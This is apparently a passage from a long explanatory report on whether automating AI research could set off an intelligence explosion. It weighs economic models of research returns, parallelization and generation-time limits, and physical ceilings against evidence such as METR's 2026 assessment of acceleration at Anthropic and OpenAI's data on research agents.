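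In Whitfill and Wu's baseline version, the elasticity was 2.58. Companies bought so much more computing power as it got cheaper that it seemed to replace labour easily. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and the largest models kept growing. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation using the number of experiments near the size of the largest models instead of the amount of computing power. These experiments became more expensive even though chips became cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers is useless without running more large experiments.

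Neither estimate deserves much confidence. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This in effect fixes the number of large experiments, which is what the second calculation is about. The baseline estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

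Even with an elasticity below 1, research might accelerate greatly before reaching a limit. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important. Unlimited AI researchers could then only double research effort if the elasticity were 0.5, but could raise it roughly 300-fold if it were 0.89.

Better software may also help little without more computing power for training. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in AI training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. About 2,700-fold came from changes that help more in larger models, leaving only about 2.6-fold that doesn't depend on size. If future improvements follow this pattern, self-improvement on fixed hardware could soon stall. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building ever larger ones. Developers whose hardware had stopped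 growing would have more reason to look for other methods.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists data, along with computing power, as something that could run short. AI systems have recently improved fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and so provide endless practice. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to such fields is more likely in the near term than a general one. In that case, much of the economy would remain a weak link.

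### Limits to parallel research

Many AI researchers speed up research only if they can work in parallel. The law of motion allows for some duplicated work through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that adding researchers can't speed up research without limit. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. Better tools can shorten the process. An accurate simulator, for example,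 could let engineers test many changes at once, but somebody would have to develop it first.

Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for using them all at once. If the tools improve as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual results hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is then necessary for an explosion on fixed hardware, but no longer sufficient.

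AI research has at least two such constraints. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily make each run shorter. The researchers also have to divide up the work and learn from each other's results. This is easier for AI systems because new copies can start with everything the others know, and Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-off improvement in coordination. But the copies' similarity is also a weakness. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

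Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he objects to forecasts that rest on r alone, especially forecasts of when the explosion will happen. Researchers have barely studied how fast parallelization technology improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find out how many agents can work on it before adding more stops helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

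### How short can a round of improvement become?

Steps that must happen in order also affect whether growth could reach infinity at a finite date, the stricter meaning of a Singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) analyses the generation time, the time one round of the feedback loop takes. An AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one, but most models of self-improvement treat progress as continuous.

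Whether AI improves continuously or one system at a time matters a great deal. Suppose an AI with ability A builds a successor with ability A + A². If improvement were continuous, at a rate of A² a year, ability would rise from 1 to infinity in one year. With one new system a year, it rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite on every date.

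To reach infinity by a certain date, the loop has to run infinitely many times before then, so the rounds must shrink fast enough to all fit into a finite time. If they take 12 months, 6, 3 and so on, they all fit into two years. If they take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the round), about 82 fit into the first five years and more than 12,000 into the next five, but the number completed by any date is always finite. Ord shows that the size of each improvement hardly matters. Adding the same amount every round is enough to reach infinity if the rounds shrink fast enough, and even enormous improvements are not enough otherwise.

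Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system. Better methods of training a model from scratch take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times considerably, but each probably has a minimum. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly finds that the length of the development cycle becomes a limit once research is fast enough.

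A minimum doubling time doesn't have to make growth slow. In Yudkowsky's simplest calculation, engineers who run on the chips they design reach infinite speed after 36 months. If no doubling could take less than a month, they would be only 64 times as fast as at the start by then, but about a billion times as fast two years later.

On the path that Ord finds plausible, progress starts exponential at the pace of human research and accelerates as AI shortens each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and eventually levels off. He adds that AI could be dangerous even without this acceleration. If it simply made research ten times as fast, every year would bring a decade of progress.

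His analysis also implies that whether a model reaches infinity depends on all future rounds. Returns above 1 over a few years are therefore evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 are evidence against it, but neither is conclusive.

### Physical limits

Growth cannot continue forever in a finite space with a finite supply of energy. Ord notes that our solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and that expansion beyond it would be slow. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Self-improvement might also stop much earlier, because the best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best hardware physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best use of its hardware.

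It is much harder to say how far away these ceilings are, but energy gives a rough idea. The Earth receives about 9,000 times as much energy from the Sun as humanity uses, and the Sun's total output is more than a billion times what reaches the Earth. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would match the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 300 years. At 30% a year, the rate in Erdil and Besiroglu's example of an economy run by AI workers, it would take about 35 years. An economy growing that fast would soon have to slow down, use less energy for each unit of output or expand beyond the Earth. But if output had grown in step with energy use, the economy would be about 9,000 times its present size when it reached that limit.

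## What has AI-assisted research shown so far?

AI systems now do much of the work inside the companies that build them. If they are starting to speed up their own development, AI should be improving faster than before, by more than growth in staff and computing power can explain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mostly because of AI. But the estimate is very uncertain, and figures for the whole industry show a smaller change or none.

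### Growing inputs, steady output

The inputs to AI research have grown very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The economists combine such inputs by averaging their growth rates, weighted by how much companies spend on each. If staff account for a third of spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, and computing power accounts for the rest and grows as fast as the supply of chips, research effort triples every year.

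Output has grown more steadily. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score, and Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The writer Ramez Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that a five-point gain corresponds to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months, which is at the fast end of the four to seven months that Tadepalli takes from METR's data.

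A steady rise in points therefore means that the time horizon grows at a constant percentage rate. If effort triples every year while that rate stays the same, research productivity falls by two thirds a year. For computer chips, it fell by less than 7% a year, according to Bloom and colleagues. The comparison is rough because AI also improves when companies train larger models, which takes no new ideas.

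Sceptics can point out that companies have to triple their effort every year just to keep progress steady. Defenders can answer that the law of motion predicts this as long as people supply the extra effort, and that progress should accelerate only once AI systems supply enough of it. This pattern fits both views. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a model in which a feedback loop can start to amplify improvements before progress visibly accelerates, and in which progress can also be rapid without such a loop.

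A more useful figure would be the computing power that companies use to run AI systems as researchers, because the loop should expand that input first. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. The nearest substitute is an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026). It shows that the median OpenAI researcher spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August. At that rate, spending would come to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Willison's best guess is that spending jumped in late July because employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

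### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that code output per person at Anthropic is eight times what it was before the company released its coding agent. The table lists this figure alongside the companies' other figures.

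| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* |
| Anthropic | Code output per person | 1 | 8 (2026) | *RSI Is the New AGI* |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development that Claude "leads" | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* |
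| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily spending on agents | Near $0 (February 2026) | About $600 (late August 2026) | Willison |
| OpenAI | Length of research task that agents complete without help 80% of the time | About 15 minutes (January to July 2026) | Similar (July 2026) | Naam |

The share of work that Claude "leads" is easy to misread, because a person still supervises that work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes it as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. This is consistent with Naam's observation that Anthropic's graph contains no tasks that AI completed autonomously. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work.

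The share of tasks Claude leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but other tasks were holding up the research, progress is hardly any faster. Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI.

OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Naam uses data from the same announcement to argue that AI is far from doing research alone. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. At that rate, an agent would complete a two-hour task made up of eight such steps about 30% of the time, unless it caught and fixed its own mistakes.

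The same systems do much better on benchmarks. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. Using Epoch's rule of thumb, Naam calculates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should manage tasks of about four hours, 16 times the 15 minutes in OpenAI's own research. He acknowledges that the two kinds of task differ, but thinks the gap is too large to be explained by that difference.

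This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how much research AI can do alone, but weaker evidence that AI's research ability has stopped improving. Researchers may give better models harder tasks of the same length, and a person may step in to save time even when the agent would eventually have succeeded. Naam's data also end in July, just before OpenAI's researchers more than tripled their spending on agents.

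### From code to progress

AI seems to increase coding much more than it increases finished software. He et al. (2026) found that the number of code contributions accepted into the shared code per developer roughly doubled at one firm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would take more than twice as much coding activity as before.

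The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code.

But Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person doesn't fit a simple weak-link model, as readers discussed under a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instant, researchers could only double their number of projects, and therefore their amount of code. An eightfold rise means that projects now contain more code, or that people write code they would not have bothered with before. Some of the extra code may be valuable, such as additional tests and experiments, but the eightfold figure doesn't show that people do eight times as much research.

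METR tested AI agents directly on a research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Human contributors had already sped up training 33-fold through 82 improvements. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, worth around $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing power each to work on the problem, a sum that would have paid people for a gain of about 4%. The agents have made only small contributions so far.

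That was a hard test, because the agents started from a program that people had already optimised heavily. The result fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples up to a certain height. The robot clears the lower branches quickly, then picks nothing more until somebody builds a taller robot. If AI research works this way, a new model might bring a burst of improvements that soon runs out, and a year of fast progress would not show that the next year will be even faster.

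### METR's inspection of Anthropic

METR went further than these measures by assessing how fast the models themselves improved. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Claude for the work.

METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gives a broader judgement, limited to well-specified tasks, and says it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

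The result depends on how METR analyses the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the industry's scores less reliable than Anthropic's.

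In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. That is much harder to argue when unreleased internal models are included. Their absence may partly explain why Epoch's public index has risen so steadily.

METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from expanding its training runs faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is a large effect, but somewhat less than a doubling due to AI, which Anthropic said in September it had not found.

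Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect. Users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The 12-fold gain applies to the newest model and the doubled pace to a whole year, but most of the gap between them probably has other causes. If duplicated work were the only cause, λ would have to be about 0.28, meaning that doubling research effort would speed up progress by only a fifth.

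Staff may be overestimating how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them take 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it gave the company's staff survey little weight, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

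METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It isn't very confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Outsiders can't fully check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that "it’s hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

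Anthropic and METR also disagree about when the change became serious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Is the loop strong enough?

An acceleration due to AI won't necessarily sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Under their test, this can happen if a one-point improvement in AI on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. A smaller gain doesn't make up for the growing difficulty of the next point.

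The economists roughly estimate that research productivity has risen 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, that compounds to a 3.3-fold annual rise, while 15% per point would compound to a sevenfold rise. They therefore conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but they see ample evidence that it is getting stronger.

The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers. If engineers overestimate this, the loop is weaker than it looks. The newer survey at Anthropic could be evidence of a stronger loop, because staff reported that their productivity had doubled since Mythos 5. Productivity doubles in about five points at 15% per point, and in about eight at 9%. The reported doubling would therefore meet the 15% threshold only if the newer model were no more than about five points better than Mythos 5, and if staff had judged their productivity correctly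 both times.

Two people who worked on the economics paper also wrote a July note on the same research (METR, 2026). They consider the effect of better AI on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop. They list many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, less than a doubling would be enough. Both estimates imply that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but they can imply very different futures, since a factor of two might disappear within a few model generations. To show that the loop was closing, AI would have to string together research tasks that take people weeks or months, without human correction. Naam expects autonomous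 self-improvement to arrive at some point, but doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, summarises the wider debate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion). Naam argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's report has since weakened that argument considerably. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but show that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. This is good evidence of diminishing returns, which alone don't rule out further acceleration.

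The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving famous open problems within about three years. He thinks persistence brings results in both fields, and that both contain many easy discoveries that nobody has got round to making. Naam also expects superhuman performance in fields where a computer can check the answers, but does not expect it to carry over to everything else. AI research is only partly such a field. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a new design works in the largest models may take months and a great deal of computing power.

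*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They agree that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They note that GPT-6 still fails at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, but some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects lasting months.

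One proposal for detecting the start of an intelligence explosion is to track the share of research contributions that come from AI and how fast algorithms become more efficient. A rise in both would be much better evidence than a rise in either alone, because AI might produce most of the contributions without speeding up progress, and algorithms might improve faster because companies hired more people. The proposal also includes having governments consider requiring companies to report such figures, since much of the relevant data exists only inside those companies.

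METR's report has led several forecasters to expect fully automated AI research sooner, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. He agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some have overreacted, and he puts the chance of full automation in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. One year of faster progress at one company seems too little to settle the date. Anthropic's staff and computing power also kept growing that year, so nobody has yet observed how much of the acceleration would remain without more of either.
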